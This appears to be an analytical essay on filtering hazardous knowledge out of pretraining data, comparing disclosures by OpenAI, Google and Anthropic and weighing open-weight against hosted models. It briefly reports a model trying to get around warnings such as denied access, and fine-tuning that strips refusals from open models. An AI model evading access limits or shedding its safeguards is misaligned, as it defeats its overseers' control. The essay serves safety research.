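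European law requires a separate document about training data, but it adds little information. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers of general-purpose models must publish under the AI Act. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which uses this template, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "filtered for quality and safety". It lists keyword rules, classifiers and other tools for removing illegal content, but much text that could help someone make a weapon is legal. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional field for other information about data processing.

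Google also describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data for Gemma 3, a family of models with downloadable weights (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The filtering was meant to make both the base and fine-tuned models less likely to produce harmful content. Google's safety policies for these models cover hate speech and dangerous instructions, among other things. The report's passage on filtering gives no figures for how much text the filter removed or how much it helped.

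OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their 2026 training data don't mention labelling harmful text or deliberately choosing when the model sees it, and neither does Google's account of the Gemma 3 filter. Developers may still use these methods without disclosing them. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI, calls the companies "incredibly secretive", which she attributes to competition and worries about copyright. Other open-weight developers don't seem to publish much either. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of brief posts, the first author of *Deep Ignorance* writes that he hasn't seen much from them about data filtering.

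### Why removal may be worth more in open models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and control who can use the model. It can also monitor requests, improve its safeguards after release and block abusive customers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

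Developers lose these options once they release the weights. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card that attackers could fine-tune the models to stop refusing, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used further reinforcement learning to bring gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, with little loss of ability. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when an interface monitored by the developer is the sole way to use the model. Their fine-tuning tests showed that restoring missing knowledge takes more work than removing refusals.

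The same reasoning is a much weaker argument for keeping toxic language out of open models, because a little fine-tuning on abusive posts would probably teach a filtered model to produce it. Meta's decision to keep toxic text is therefore compatible with OpenAI's decision to remove weapons knowledge from its open models.

Filtering one open model also protects the public less if attackers can download a different one. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible and found that, on most of its evaluations of biological capability, at least one existing open model still came close. How much a developer achieves by paying for filtering therefore depends partly on what its competitors release.

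Companies that host their models also have reasons to filter training data, since users can jailbreak a hosted model and thieves could steal its weights. OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-4o, which it served only through its own products and interfaces. Hosted models have other safeguards too, so their developers can filter less aggressively.

### Why these reports can't isolate one choice

System cards compare a new model with its predecessor, and the two usually differ in almost everything. In one test of whether models respect warnings such as denied access, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around them 64% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. The new pretraining data may have contributed to this improvement, but so may the changes to reinforcement learning and other training. Separating their effects would require training Astra again on the old pretraining data.

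Training a second version of a deployed model would be very expensive. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, about 100 times as many as each of Tice and colleagues' runs. A company has little commercial reason to spend that much on a version it expects to be worse.

Smaller paired models are affordable, and Chen and colleagues' study shows that at least one company has trained some. The company's researchers could train another model on the same CBRN documents with labels, and one more with those documents placed only at the end of pretraining. They could then train all the models to refuse dangerous requests and compare how well the refusals survive jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether the differences grow or shrink as models approach the size of deployed ones.
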